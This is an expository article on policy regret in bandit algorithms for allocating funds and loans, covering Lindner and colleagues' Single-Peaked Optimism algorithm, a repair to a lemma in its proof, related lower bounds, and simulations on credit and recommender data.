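# Policy regret and the long-term impact of machine-learning decisions

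## The allocation problem and two ways to measure regret

Policy regret measures how far a decision-maker falls short of the best available plan when each decision changes what later decisions will yield. The idea comes from online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions with feedback along the way. In *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret*, Lindner, Heidari and Krause (2021) proposed it as a standard for algorithms that allocate loans, funds and other opportunities.

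Lindner and colleagues use the running example of a city that funds several communities at the start of every fiscal period. The communities differ in wealth, racial composition and, for historical reasons, how much prosperity they can at first produce with a given sum. City officials don't know how each community would develop under steady funding, and they can only find out by funding it and observing the result. A planner who relies on last year's returns will keep funding the communities that already do well. A poorer community whose returns would have grown with funding then gets little, so its returns stay low and the records seem to justify the planner's choices. Lindner and colleagues see the same problem in assigning police to neighbourhoods, grants to research institutions and loans to students.

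### Communities as arms

A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which a decision-maker repeatedly picks one of several options and learns the payoff of only the one it picks. The options are called arms, after the lever of a slot machine, and each choice is called a pull. In the city example, an arm is a whole community, not an individual resident, and a pull is one grant. The total number of pulls, T, is called the horizon.

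Each arm i has a reward curve fᵢ, which is unknown at the start. The m-th pull of that arm gives a reward of fᵢ(m), a number between 0 and 1, and Fᵢ(m) is the sum of its first m rewards. An arm's reward changes only when the decision-maker pulls it. These are "rested" arms, unlike "restless" arms, which change over time whatever the decision-maker does. Lindner and colleagues chose rested arms because they study change that the decisions themselves cause.

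A policy, π, is a rule that picks the next arm from the record of past pulls and payoffs. If it pulls arm i a total of nᵢ times, it earns

r_T(π) = F₁(n₁) + F₂(n₂) + … + F_N(n_N).

This sum depends only on how many times each arm is pulled. Funding one community for ten years and then another for ten earns the same total reward as alternating between them for twenty, so finding the best plan means finding the best way to split T pulls among N arms.

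### External regret and policy regret

Regret is the gap between what an algorithm earned and what some rival plan would have earned. The difficulty lies in "would have". Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, showed that the usual definition handles it badly once payoffs depend on earlier choices. Write uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) for the payoff in round t after the choices x₁ to xₜ, and X₁, X₂, … for the choices the algorithm actually made. External regret, in terms of rewards instead of the losses that Arora and colleagues use, is

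max over arms y of E Σₜ [ uₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y) − uₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) ],

where E is the average over any random choices the algorithm makes. The rival plan picks y in every round, but the formula credits it with the payoffs that the algorithm's own history produced. As Arora and colleagues point out, this describes an impossible situation: the environment reacts to one sequence of choices while the player secretly makes another. It also opens a way to cheat. An algorithm can score well by finding an action that ruins the payoffs of every option and repeating it, since its rivals then look as bad as it does.

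Policy regret gives the rival plan its own history:

max over arms y of Σₜ uₜ(y, …, y) − E Σₜ uₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ).

If payoffs ignore the past, the two formulas agree. Lindner and colleagues use the second idea in the notation of their model. With OPT standing for the policy that earns the most over the horizon, policy regret is

r_T(OPT) − E r_T(π).

They want the regret to be sub-linear, meaning that for a fixed set of reward curves, the average regret per decision (the regret divided by T) should tend to zero as T grows. They also argue that this is a fair goal.

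*Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits* (Heidari, Kearns and Roth, 2016) gives an example in which the two measures differ widely. There are two arms and a horizon of 100 pulls. Arm 1 gives a reward of i/100 on its i-th pull, so its reward rises from 0.01 to 1 over 100 pulls. Arm 2 always gives 0.1. An algorithm that always pulls arm 2 therefore gets a total reward of 100 × 0.1 = 10.

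The algorithm's external regret depends on the reward arm 1 would have given in each round. Because the algorithm has never pulled arm 1, that reward is always 0.01, for a total of 1 over 100 rounds. Arm 2 gave a total of 10, so it counts as the best fixed arm, and external regret, the conventional measure, is zero. But pulling arm 1 every time would have earned (1 + 2 + … + 100)/100 = 50.5, so the policy regret is 40.5, about four fifths of the attainable total.

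Arm 1's reward does not exceed arm 2's until the eleventh pull, and its running total does not match arm 2's until the nineteenth. A longer horizon does not help the algorithm. If arm 1's reward climbs to 1 over its first 100 pulls and stays there, always pulling arm 2 earns 0.9T − 49.5 less than always pulling arm 1 for any horizon T of 100 or more, so the regret grows linearly in T.

Reducing external regret can make policy regret worse. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) constructs a setting in which a player cannot keep both low. If the player's previous two actions were the same, repeating that action earns ½ and switching earns 1. If the previous two actions differ, the payoff is 0 whatever the player does. Repeating one action forever is the best policy, but its external regret grows linearly because switching would have earned 1 instead of ½ in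 every round. The only way to reduce external regret is to keep the history so mixed that the payoff is 0. The same paper proves that the conflict disappears when both sides of a game run suitably stable learning algorithms, but there is no obvious reason to expect a community's response to funding to behave like such an algorithm.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Policy regret is the more sensible target, but no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret without further assumptions. Arora and colleagues proved this with an environment in which the first choice determines all later rewards. (The field calls a worst-case environment an "adversary", whether or not anyone is behind it.) Suppose the algorithm picks a certain arm first with probability p above zero. If it starts with that arm, every later pull of any arm gives a reward of 0. If it starts with another, every later pull gives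 1. The expected shortfall against a plan that sticks to a different arm is p(T − 1), which grows linearly. With two arms, one must have p of at least ½, so the environment can cause an expected shortfall of at least 49.5 over 100 rounds. The algorithm has no information when it makes the first choice and cannot undo it. Its external regret is zero, since all arms give the same reward from the second round on.

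Limited memory restores a guarantee. Suppose that the payoff depends only on the current choice and the m choices before it. Arora and colleagues then take any ordinary bandit algorithm and slow it down. It picks an arm, pulls it for a whole batch of τ rounds, and learns only the batch's average payoff. The first m rounds of a batch may still reflect the previous arm, at a cost of at most m. After that, the payoffs are exactly those of a plan that had pulled this arm all along. If the original algorithm has external regret R(J) over J rounds, the slowed version has policy regret of at most

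τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the middle term and increase the first. For EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm whose external regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, the best batch length is of order T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the policy regret over T = 1,000,000 rounds is 10,000, or one per cent of T.

In 2012 it was not known whether any algorithm could do better. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) showed that T^(2/3) was the limit when losses may drift. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved the same limit, up to logarithmic factors, for losses that stay between 0 and 1. In the second paper's environment, only the player's previous choice affects the current loss, because the environment reacts to the player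 only by adding an extra loss when the player changes arms. The losses of all arms rise and fall together, with one arm slightly better than the rest. The player has to switch arms to tell whether a low loss comes from a better arm or from a moment when all losses are low, and the extra losses add up if the player switches often enough to find out.

None of this helps the city, because what a community does with its thirtieth grant depends on all twenty-nine before it, however long ago they came. Heidari and colleagues make the same point about their model, where payoffs also depend on the number of pulls so far. For repeated games, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that a single early move can alter opponents' play well beyond any fixed window of m rounds, though they too find that regret is linear in the worst case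 if memory is unrestricted. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, keeps the window and gets regret of order √T in games with hidden information. This improves on T^(2/3) because the opponent reacts according to a fixed, smooth rule that the learner can learn.

### One repeated arm or the best sequence

The formula of Arora and colleagues compares the algorithm with a plan that repeats one arm throughout. They also consider plans that may switch arms up to a fixed number of times. OPT in the 2021 formula is the best of all possible sequences. Malik, Li and Singh (2022), in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, call the first measure "constant action" policy regret and the last "complete" policy regret, and they give a two-arm case in which the two differ. Pulling an arm gives a loss of 1 if the player also pulled it in the previous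 round, and 0 otherwise. A player who always pulls the same arm has a total loss of T − 1. No constant plan does better, so the player's constant-action regret is zero. Alternating between the arms gives no loss, so the player's complete policy regret is T − 1.

For communities, whether the distinction matters depends on the curves. Heidari and colleagues proved that if every curve only rises, some single arm is the best plan for the whole horizon, and the two measures coincide. If a plan uses two arms, giving all their pulls to the one whose last payoff was at least as high cannot lower the total, because the curves never fall.

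This argument fails when curves fall. Suppose two communities each yield a reward of 1 for each of their first 50 grants and nothing afterwards. Over 100 rounds, the best sequence funds both and collects 100, while the best repeated choice collects 50. The gap stays at 50 over longer horizons, so it shrinks as a share of T. Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that, for the curves they study, always pulling the arm with the highest asymptote (the level a curve approaches after very many pulls) already has sub-linear policy regret. The stricter comparison therefore matters at horizons of ordinary length, such as that of a city budget.

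### The single-peaked assumption

Since the city cannot rely on short memories, Lindner and colleagues restrict the shape of the curves instead. Malik and colleagues show that having payoffs depend on pull counts is not enough of a restriction, because worst-case regret is again linear if the counts cover the whole horizon and the curves can take any shape.

A reward curve is single-peaked if it rises with diminishing returns, each increase no larger than the last, until it reaches a tipping point and then falls. Payoffs of 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.30 fit the definition. The fall may be gentle or sudden. Either phase may be absent, so curves that always rise (with diminishing returns) and curves that always fall both qualify. Heidari and colleagues had used a different algorithm for each of those two cases and had listed arms that "improve initially, then decay" as an open problem.

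The authors justify the shape on economic grounds. Early funds do the most good, each further sum adds less, and past saturation more investment lowers the return. They hold that a planner may know this much from experience in the field without knowing any particular curve. The claim is plausible, but they support it with no measured curves in the city example. The evidence Heidari and colleagues cite for diminishing returns comes from laboratory studies of human learning, and their motivating case is crowdsourcing, where a worker improves with practice or tires of a dull task. Applying that evidence to the development of a whole community is an analogy.

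*Rising Rested Bandits* (2024) gives the same economic reading of diminishing returns, but they are useful to an algorithm because they limit how high an arm's future payoffs can be. If an arm's last two payoffs were 0.30 and 0.32, the next can be at most 0.34, and the one after that at most 0.36. Once a curve has begun to fall, its latest payoff is the upper limit. The Single-Peaked Optimism algorithm ranks arms by limits of this kind. Without diminishing returns, an arm that has paid nothing for fifty pulls might pay 1 on every later pull, and its record so far would look the same as that of an arm that never will. According to *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (2024), guarantees for rising arms are impossible without diminishing returns.

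Lindner and colleagues concede that the assumption can be too restrictive, for example when a reward falls and later rises again. A district would have such a curve if years of construction drove out trade before a new rail line brought it back. An algorithm that assumed the first decline was permanent would underrate the district. The definition also rules out slow starts, such as a clinic or school that achieves little until its funding passes some threshold and a great deal after that. Heidari and colleagues also left rising curves of this kind as an open question.

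Using rested arms rules out other effects too. A grant to one community cannot help or harm its neighbour, and a recession cannot shift any community's curve. A community also cannot deteriorate while it waits, so if the city passes it over for twenty years, it will respond to its next grant as it would have at the start.

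## What has been proved about the algorithm and about any algorithm

Single-Peaked Optimism (SPO), an algorithm by Lindner and colleagues, adds up the upper limits on each arm's payoffs over all remaining rounds and pulls the arm with the largest sum.

### How Single-Peaked Optimism chooses

SPO needs to know the horizon T in advance. It begins by pulling every arm about log T times (the natural logarithm, and at least twice), which for T = 100 means five times each. From then on it makes a forecast for every arm before each pull. Suppose that R rounds remain and that arm i has had n pulls. If its last payoff was at least as high as the one before, SPO extends the last increase, Δᵢ(n) = fᵢ(n) − fᵢ(n − 1), in a straight line until the payoff reaches 1, the highest possible value. The forecast is then

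min(1, fᵢ(n) + Δᵢ(n)) + min(1, fᵢ(n) + 2Δᵢ(n)) + … + min(1, fᵢ(n) + RΔᵢ(n)).

If the last payoff was lower than the one before, the arm is past its peak, and SPO forecasts a constant payoff from then on, for a total of R · fᵢ(n). SPO pulls the arm with the highest forecast, observes the payoff and recalculates. For single-peaked curves, the forecasts can be too high but never too low.

Suppose T = 100 and there are two communities, arms A and B. A always yields 0.5. B yields 0.8n/(n + 10) on its n-th pull, so it starts at about 0.07 and climbs towards 0.8. After five pulls of each, 90 rounds remain and A's forecast is 90 × 0.5 = 45. B's last two payoffs were 0.229 and 0.267. A straight line with that slope reaches 1 within 20 more pulls, which makes B's forecast about 83, so SPO pulls B. B's forecast shrinks as its increases get smaller, but it stays above A's, and B yields more than A from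 its seventeenth pull. SPO therefore gives B all 90 remaining pulls and collects 60.0. The best plan, which pulls B from the start, collects 61.2, so SPO's policy regret is about 1.1. A greedy rule, which pulls whichever arm yielded more last time, chooses A after the same ten pulls and never returns to B. It collects 48.4, so its regret is about 12.8.

Optimism adds regret when an arm pays less than forecast. If B had levelled off at its twelfth pull, with a payoff of 0.436, the thirteenth pull would have shown no increase. B's forecast would then have dropped to 0.436 per round, and SPO would have returned to A permanently, with a regret of about 2.6.

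### The guarantee and a gap in its proof

Lindner and colleagues prove that SPO has sub-linear policy regret on every single-peaked bandit. Their theorem assumes noise-free payoffs, a known horizon, and reward curves that stay the same as the horizon grows. The average regret per decision therefore tends to zero as the horizon grows, but the theorem gives no bound on how quickly.

The proof starts from the fact that every curve has an asymptote, because it stays between 0 and 1 and eventually only rises or only falls. Call the highest asymptote a*. Always pulling one arm with that asymptote gives sub-linear regret, and splitting the pulls among several such arms adds little regret. The remaining step is to show that any arm with a lower asymptote aᵢ gets a vanishing share of the pulls.

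Suppose SPO pulls such an arm after the initial phase. Its forecast must be at least as high as a best arm's, which is at least R times the best arm's current payoff. If T is large enough, log T pulls have brought every arm close to its asymptote. A falling arm has a flat forecast, so it could only win with a current payoff as high as the best arm's, which it does not have. A rising arm can win only through its slope, and the inequality between the forecasts then implies

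T · Δᵢ(n) ≥ a* − aᵢ.

Lindner and colleagues rule this out with Lemma 6 in their appendix, according to which T · Δᵢ(n) tends to zero whenever the number of pulls n grows without bound, however slowly, as T grows.

That lemma is false, and arm B is a counterexample. Its increase on pull n is 8/((n + 9)(n + 10)), or roughly 8/n² for large n. For T = 1,000,000, log T is about 14 and T · Δ(14) is about 14,500. For T = 1,000,000,000, log T is about 21 and the product is about 8.6 million. The published proof correctly establishes that t · Δᵢ(n) tends to zero as n grows for any fixed t, but then lets t grow with T. It justifies this step with the dominated convergence theorem, which requires an upper bound with a finite sum over all t, but the bound it uses is t, and 1 + 2 + 3 + … has no finite sum.

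The theorem still holds, because diminishing returns imply a weaker fact that is enough to prove it, namely that n · Δᵢ(n) tends to zero. Between pull n/2 and pull n, a rising arm's payoff increases about n/2 times, each time by at least Δᵢ(n). These increases add up to fᵢ(n) − fᵢ(n/2), which tends to zero because both payoffs approach the same asymptote, so n · Δᵢ(n) tends to zero as well. Suppose a weaker rising arm kept one per cent of the pulls however long the horizon. At its last pull, n would be about T/100, so T · Δᵢ(n) would be about 100 · n · Δᵢ(n). This tends to zero, which contradicts the inequality above. The same reasoning works for any other fixed share.

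The repair changes what the proof establishes about individual arms. The original conclusion was that, for long horizons, SPO never pulls a weaker arm after the initial phase. But if B is replaced with an arm C whose reward is 0.4n/(n + 10), which never reaches A's 0.5, SPO pulls C about 4,400 times before it stops when T = 1,000,000, or 0.44 per cent of the horizon. The number of pulls grows like the square root of T, so at T = 100,000,000 the share is a tenth of that. Heidari and colleagues use the same faulty step in their 2016 proof for rising arms, and the same repair works there.

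The published proof also requires the initial phase to pull every arm past its peak. If one arm peaks at pull 50, log T must exceed 50, so T must exceed 5 × 10²¹. This requirement limits the proof, but not necessarily the algorithm. Because SPO's forecasts are never too low, a best arm's forecast is at least about a* per round when many rounds remain, even before that arm has peaked. A weaker arm that has received a fixed share of the pulls in a very long horizon will be far past its peak. The repaired argument therefore needs only two initial pulls per arm, though it still gives no horizon at which the regret becomes small.

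### Explicit bounds when curves only rise or only fall

Heidari and colleagues had already given explicit bounds for the two special cases. Their algorithm for rising arms pulls all remaining arms in turn and keeps two estimates of each arm's total reward over the horizon. The optimistic estimate extends the last increase in a straight line, as SPO does, and the pessimistic one assumes the arm has stopped improving. The algorithm drops an arm once its optimistic total is below another arm's pessimistic total.

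Let τ(T) be the number of pulls of each arm needed for the best arm to eliminate all the others in this way. With N arms, the policy regret is at most N · τ(T), because the algorithm wastes at most that many pulls and each reduces the total reward by at most 1. In the example with arms A and B, τ(100) is 20, so the bound is 40. The algorithm's actual regret is about 4.4, compared with 1.1 for SPO. SPO does better here because it doesn't keep pulling A while waiting for certainty about B. Heidari and colleagues also construct curves on which no algorithm can improve on N · τ(T) by more than a constant factor. τ(T) can be as large as the horizon, and a planner cannot calculate the bound beforehand because τ(T) depends on the unknown curves.

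Lindner and colleagues prove a much stronger result for falling arms, where the greedy rule has a policy regret of at most N, whatever the horizon. The greedy rule goes by each arm's last payoff, while a planner who knew the curves would go by the next one, and this difference wastes at most one pull per arm. After its initial phase, SPO makes the same choices as the greedy rule on such curves, but the initial phase can add up to about N log T to its regret. Lindner and colleagues accept that the greedy rule is preferable if the planner knows that every curve falls, but SPO has the advantage of not needing that knowledge.

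### Curves that depend on the horizon

A city with T budgets to allocate would like to know how much it could lose over all of them. *Mitigating Disparity while Maximizing Reward* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2022) proves that for every horizon T there is a set of rising curves, all with diminishing returns, on which an algorithm has regret proportional to T, even if it knows T.

In an example of the construction with ten arms and T = 1,000, every arm's payoff rises by 0.001 per pull for its first 100 pulls. Nine arms then stay at 0.1, while the tenth keeps rising and reaches 1 at its thousandth pull. Pulling the rising arm throughout collects about 500, and pulling any other collects about 95. The arms' payoffs are identical until the rising arm has been pulled more than 100 times. If all ten arms levelled off, any deterministic algorithm would pull at least one of them no more than 100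 times. If that arm is instead the one that keeps rising, the algorithm receives the same payoffs and makes the same pulls. It therefore collects at most about 95, which is at least 405 less than it would have collected by pulling the rising arm throughout.

SPO does worse than that on these curves. After the initial phase, it pulls one arm until the 101st pull shows no increase, then moves on to another. If the good arm is one of the last two it would test, SPO has 178 rounds left after testing the other eight. By then, its forecast for an untested arm is slightly lower than for an arm with a steady reward of 0.1, so it stops exploring and ends with a total reward of about 59.

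Regret can grow linearly with the horizon T even when there are only two arms. In *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, Blum and Ravichandran (2024) give an example in which the rewards of both arms rise at the same rate until pull T/2, when one levels off at ½ and the other continues to 1. For T = 1,000, the better arm collects 500 over the horizon. An algorithm that has spent 500 pulls on the worse arm ends with 375 if it stays and 250 if it switches. A random choice between the arms is right half the time, so the expected loss is still at least about 62. *Rising Rested Bandits* contains a formal result of this kind for any algorithm, with a worst-case regret of at least about T/64 for two arms without noise.

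These examples don't contradict the theorem about SPO, which fixes the curves and then lets T grow. In the examples, the curves are chosen after T and bend at a point that depends on it. If we keep the ten curves built for T = 1,000 but extend the horizon to 1,000,000, with the good arm staying at 1 once it gets there, SPO needs at most about 900 pulls to discard the nine poor arms. Its regret is then about 860, or less than 0.1 per cent of T. But a city with only a thousand budgets faces T = 1,000, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that horizon.

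### Guarantees as a share of the best total

If every algorithm has linear regret in the worst case, the growth of regret does not distinguish good algorithms from bad ones. Patil and colleagues therefore use the competitive ratio, which is the worst-case ratio of the best plan's total reward to the algorithm's. In the ten-arm example, a deterministic algorithm has a competitive ratio of at least 500/95, or about 5. Their general lower bound for N arms is N/2.

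They also give an algorithm whose ratio is of order N at every horizon, without knowing the horizon. It finds the largest number of pulls any arm has had, optimistically estimates the total reward each arm would have given after that many pulls, and pulls the arm with the highest estimate. It also keeps pulling each arm until that arm stops improving. Pulling the arms in turn has a ratio of order N². If nine of ten arms always give a reward of 0 and the tenth rises to 1 over 1,000 pulls, then splitting 1,000 pulls evenly gives the tenth arm 100 pulls and collects a total reward of about 5 out of a possible 500.

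A ratio of order N is still a weak guarantee, because an algorithm that picks one arm at random and pulls only that arm collects, on average, at least 1/N of the best plan's total. This holds for reward curves of any shape, since pulling an arm T times earns at least as much as the best plan earns from it. The algorithm of Patil and colleagues gives a similar guarantee on every run instead of on average.

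Using randomness better improves the ratio considerably. Blum and Ravichandran's algorithm chooses an arm at random and keeps pulling it as long as its payoff stays above a straight line from zero to the best arm's final payoff. When the payoff drops below the line, the algorithm discards the arm and chooses another at random. Diminishing returns keep the best arm above the line, so the algorithm never discards it, and it keeps pulling a poor arm only while that arm's payoff is reasonably high. The ratio is of order √N if the best arm's final payoff is known. Otherwise, the algorithm uses half the horizon to estimate that payoff, and the ratio worsens by a factor of order log N.

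No randomised algorithm can get below √N/3, where N is the number of arms. If there are 100 arms, T = 10,000, and every arm but one levels off at 0.1 after 1,000 pulls, an algorithm can pull at most ten arms that many times, so its chance of finding the good one is about one in ten. For 100 arms, the lower bound is about 3.3 for randomised algorithms and 50 for deterministic ones. The deterministic bound is higher because the curves can be chosen so that the algorithm will miss the good arm.

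These worst cases rely on an arm that rises in a straight line, the least concave shape that diminishing returns allow. In *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025) assume that after t pulls each arm has reached at least (t/T)^β of its payoff at pull T, where β lies between 0 and 1. If β is 1, this adds nothing to diminishing returns. If β is ½, an arm has to reach at least half its final payoff within a quarter of the horizon. The ratio then improves from order √N to order N^(β/(1+β)), which they prove is the best possible order. For 1,000 arms and β = ½, ignoring constants, it falls from about 32 to 10. Their algorithm replaces the straight-line threshold with a curved one that depends on β, so β must be known or learned from similar past problems. A city could hardly count on knowing β or having such problems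 to learn from, and communities that develop slowly push β towards 1, where the improvement disappears.

Regret becomes sub-linear again, with a definite rate, if we assume instead that the curves level off quickly. Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, lists a bound that Metelli and colleagues published in 2022. If an arm's n-th increase is at most 1/n^c, with c above 1, the regret is of order N · T^(1/c), up to logarithmic factors. For c = 2 this grows like √T, the same rate as the number of pulls that SPO wasted on arm C.

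The positive results about ratios cover only arms whose rewards never fall, so the algorithms' guarantees do not extend to single-peaked bandits. The lower bounds do apply to them, because rewards that never fall are a special case of single-peaked rewards. Patil and colleagues list the single-peaked case as a question for further work.

### Noisy payoffs

A real community's results in a given year would also depend on luck. SPO is sensitive to such noise because its forecast multiplies the difference between two payoffs by the number of rounds left. With 1,000 rounds to go, an error of 0.01 in that difference is enough to raise the forecast to its cap of 1 within 100 rounds. For noisy payoffs, Lindner and colleagues replace the straight-line forecast with a linear program and prove that the program gives a valid upper limit on a rising arm's future reward. They do not prove a regret bound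 for the resulting algorithm, and they leave bounds under general noise to future work.

Several such bounds now exist for rising arms. *Rising Rested Bandits* gives an algorithm with regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, provided that the curves level off fast enough. *Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift* (Amichay and Mansour, 2025) studies arms whose average payoff rises in a straight line, so an algorithm that knew the slopes exactly could predict later average payoffs. Its algorithm pulls each arm 2M times, estimates the slope by comparing the average of the first M payoffs with that of the next M, and then commits to the arm with the highest predicted total. The error in the slope is of order 1/M^(3/2), which leads to an error of order T²/M^(3/2) in the predicted total over the whole horizon. The trial pulls add regret of order M per arm. These two sources of regret balance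 when M is of order T^(4/5), and the regret for N arms is then of order N^(3/5) · T^(4/5), up to logarithmic factors.

Amichay and Mansour prove that no algorithm can do better by more than such factors. For a million rounds, T^(4/5) is about 63,000, while √T, the usual rate for noisy arms with fixed average payoffs, is 1,000. Noise therefore adds a lot of regret even when the planner knows the shape of every curve. Ravichandran also shows that the √N ratio nearly holds if the rewards are only approximately concave, as when a small amount of noise is added to a concave curve. These results cover only arms that keep rising or level off, not communities whose returns eventually fall.

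## What simulations and systems in use show

Lindner and colleagues ran their experiments with the version of SPO for noisy payoffs, which solves a linear program each time it updates an arm's forecast.

### Forecasting from noisy payoffs

Suppose every observed payoff lies within a known margin of the true one. For each arm, the algorithm finds the curve with the highest total reward over the remaining rounds, among all curves that stay between 0 and 1, never fall, have diminishing returns and pass within the margin of every observation so far. It uses that total as its forecast. The total and the constraints are linear in the curve's values v₁, v₂, and so on, so this is a linear program. For example, diminishing returns means that vⱼ − vⱼ₋₁ ≤ vⱼ₋₁ − vⱼ₋₂.

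If an arm has observed payoffs of 0.30, 0.42 and 0.50, each within 0.02 of the truth, the steepest possible final increase is 0.12, from 0.40 (the lowest possible second value) to 0.52 (the highest possible third value). The increase before it must have been at least as large, which puts the first value at 0.28, the lowest value its margin allows. Continuing at the same slope, the payoffs rise through 0.64, 0.76 and 0.88 to 1, and total 9.28 over ten remaining rounds. Extending the raw observations in a straight line, with a slope of 0.08, would have given 8.68.

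If the fourth observation is 0.44, the true payoff is at most 0.46, while the third true payoff was at least 0.48. No rising curve fits, so the program has no solution. The algorithm then treats the arm as past its peak and forecasts 0.46 for every remaining round. It can fail to detect a smaller drop. If the fourth observation is 0.47, the true payoff could still have risen from 0.48 to 0.49, but the forecast slope is then only 0.01.

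The program can also fail when the increases get larger, as with observations of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.30, which fit no permitted curve. The algorithm would treat a community with this slow start as one in decline and hold its forecast at 0.32.

Under Theorem 2 of Lindner and colleagues, the forecast is a valid upper limit for a rising arm if the true payoffs lie within their margins. The theorem does not bound regret. The forecast is also the lowest valid limit, because some permitted curve reaches it.

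Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so the margins can only hold with high probability. To keep the chance of any margin failing below 5 per cent over 2,000 rounds, each may fail with a probability of about 1 in 39,000, so it must extend roughly 4.2 standard deviations on either side. If the standard deviation is 0.05, that is 0.21. Suppose an arm has paid exactly 0.5 on each of n pulls. Those rewards are still consistent with a steady climb from 0.29 to 0.71, so the forecast slope is 0.42/(n − 1), which falls to 0.01 only after 43 pulls. Noise of this size can therefore lead SPO to keep choosing a mediocre arm for a long time.

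### Results on synthetic curves

Lindner and colleagues compared SPO with six other algorithms. Two were the greedy rule and EXP3. A third, the "one-step-optimistic" rule, pulls the arm with the highest upper limit on the payoff from the next pull alone. The fourth, R-EXP3, is a variant of EXP3 for payoffs that change over time. The last two are variants of UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that pulls the arm with the highest plausible average payoff. One gives old payoffs less weight, and the other uses only payoffs from a recent window.

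Of these six, only the one-step rule uses the shape of the curves. SPO's lead over EXP3 or the UCB variants may therefore come partly from its use of this extra information. The comparison with the one-step rule is more informative, because the main difference there is how far ahead each algorithm looks.

The horizons run up to 20,000 pulls for a synthetic example, 2,000 for credit data and 3,000 for a simulated recommender. In the credit and recommender tests, each algorithm ran at 100 different horizons, with results averaged over 30 random seeds. The measure is policy regret divided by the horizon. Lindner and colleagues present the results as graphs instead of tables, so it is easier to rank the algorithms than to give an exact figure for SPO's advantage.

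One pair of synthetic curves shows how the other algorithms can fail. By Lindner and colleagues' formulas, arm 1 peaks at about 0.95 near its 320th pull and then sinks towards 0.5, while arm 2 peaks at only 0.75 but settles at 0.6. Without noise, a greedy rule that has tried each arm once chooses arm 1 and never leaves it, because even 0.5 is more than the 0.35 that arm 2 yielded on its first pull. In the long run, the rule gets 0.1 less per round than it would from arm 2. SPO forecasts high rewards for arm 2 because of its steep early growth, so it tries that arm no later than when arm 1 begins to fall, and eventually settles on it. On other pairs of curves, some of the simpler algorithms did about as well as SPO.

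For curves that only rise, the comparison also included the elimination algorithm of Heidari and colleagues. SPO performed about as well as that algorithm on one family of curves and clearly better on the others. In one of the harder families, an arm's payoff on its t-th pull is 1 − t^(−0.1). This payoff approaches 1 but does not reach 0.5 until pull 1,024, while the rival arm's payoff approaches 0.5 from below. The elimination algorithm did especially badly once the payoffs were noisy, as expected of an algorithm designed for exact payoffs.

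SPO did worse than ordinary UCB when payoffs had fixed averages. Lindner and colleagues tested this on 30 random problems, each with ten arms whose average payoffs lay between 0 and 1. SPO still found the best arm but took longer. UCB can average an arm's payoffs, and the uncertainty in that estimate shrinks with every pull, whereas SPO also has to rule out that the arm's payoffs are still growing.

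### The simulated recommender

In the recommender test, the arms are four items that a system can show to a user, and the payoff is the user's engagement. An item has a lasting value v, a novelty factor n, and two constants, γ and c, that control how quickly novelty wears off and how strongly engagement returns to v. Starting from f(0) = 0, the payoff of the t-th showing satisfies

f(t) = f(t − 1) + nγᵗ − c(f(t) − v).

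For example, with v = 0.5, n = 0.12, γ = 0.9 and c = 0.05, engagement is 0.13 on the first showing, peaks at 0.81 on the nineteenth and then gradually falls to 0.5. A system that chooses items by recent engagement can keep showing novel items instead of items with a higher lasting value.

SPO had much lower regret than the other algorithms at long horizons, here and on three more randomly generated versions of the problem. At short horizons it did worse, and Lindner and colleagues accept that standard algorithms are preferable in that case. SPO has to use pulls to find out which arms have potential, and a short horizon leaves too few rounds to benefit from that information.

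The simulation favours SPO because its curves come from a formula chosen to rise and then fall. It also models novelty oddly, since an item's first showing is among the least engaging. Real users might well respond most to the first showing. The curves would then only fall, and the greedy rule would be hard to beat.

### What the credit simulation measures

The credit test is the only one based on real data. Lindner and colleagues used credit scores from 2003 for four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and estimates of how likely people with each score were to repay a loan. They sampled applicants from each group and sorted them by score. In each round, a bank chooses one group and lends to the best remaining applicant in it. Each group is therefore an arm, and each loan is a pull.

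A repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150, with scores kept between 300 and 850. Ignoring those limits, a borrower who repays with probability p can expect a change of

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive if p exceeds 2/3. In a second version, the reward is the bank's own profit, with +1 for a repaid loan and −4 for a default. The expected profit is 5p − 4, so the bank gains only if p exceeds 0.8. A borrower with a repayment probability of 0.75 would gain about 19 points on average, while the bank would lose 0.25.

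SPO had the lowest regret at long horizons when the reward was the change in scores. Its lead shrank with more noise, and at short horizons the greedy rule and the UCB variants could do better. When the reward was the bank's profit, the curves fell almost everywhere, and the greedy and one-step rules were best, as the theory for falling arms predicts.

The definition of the reward in the first version is not entirely clear. Lindner and colleagues define it as the change in a group's mean credit score, which could mean the change due to the latest loan or the total change since the start. Their explanation of the curves fits the total. They write that the curve rises while borrowers are creditworthy, flattens as they become less so, and falls once new borrowers tend to default. The change due to each loan would instead mostly fall from the start, because each borrower is less likely to repay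 than the one before. It could rise briefly at first, because people near the maximum score of 850 have little room to gain. The instructions in their code repository do not define the reward.

The difference matters because a bandit algorithm adds up the rewards of all its pulls. Suppose four loans to one group change its mean score by +10, +6, −4 and −8, in arbitrary units. The total change after each loan is then 10, 16, 12 and 4. If those totals are the rewards, they add up to 42, although the mean has risen by only 4. The last loan lowers the mean by 8 but still has a reward of 4. An algorithm could therefore have low policy regret while making loans that harm the group.

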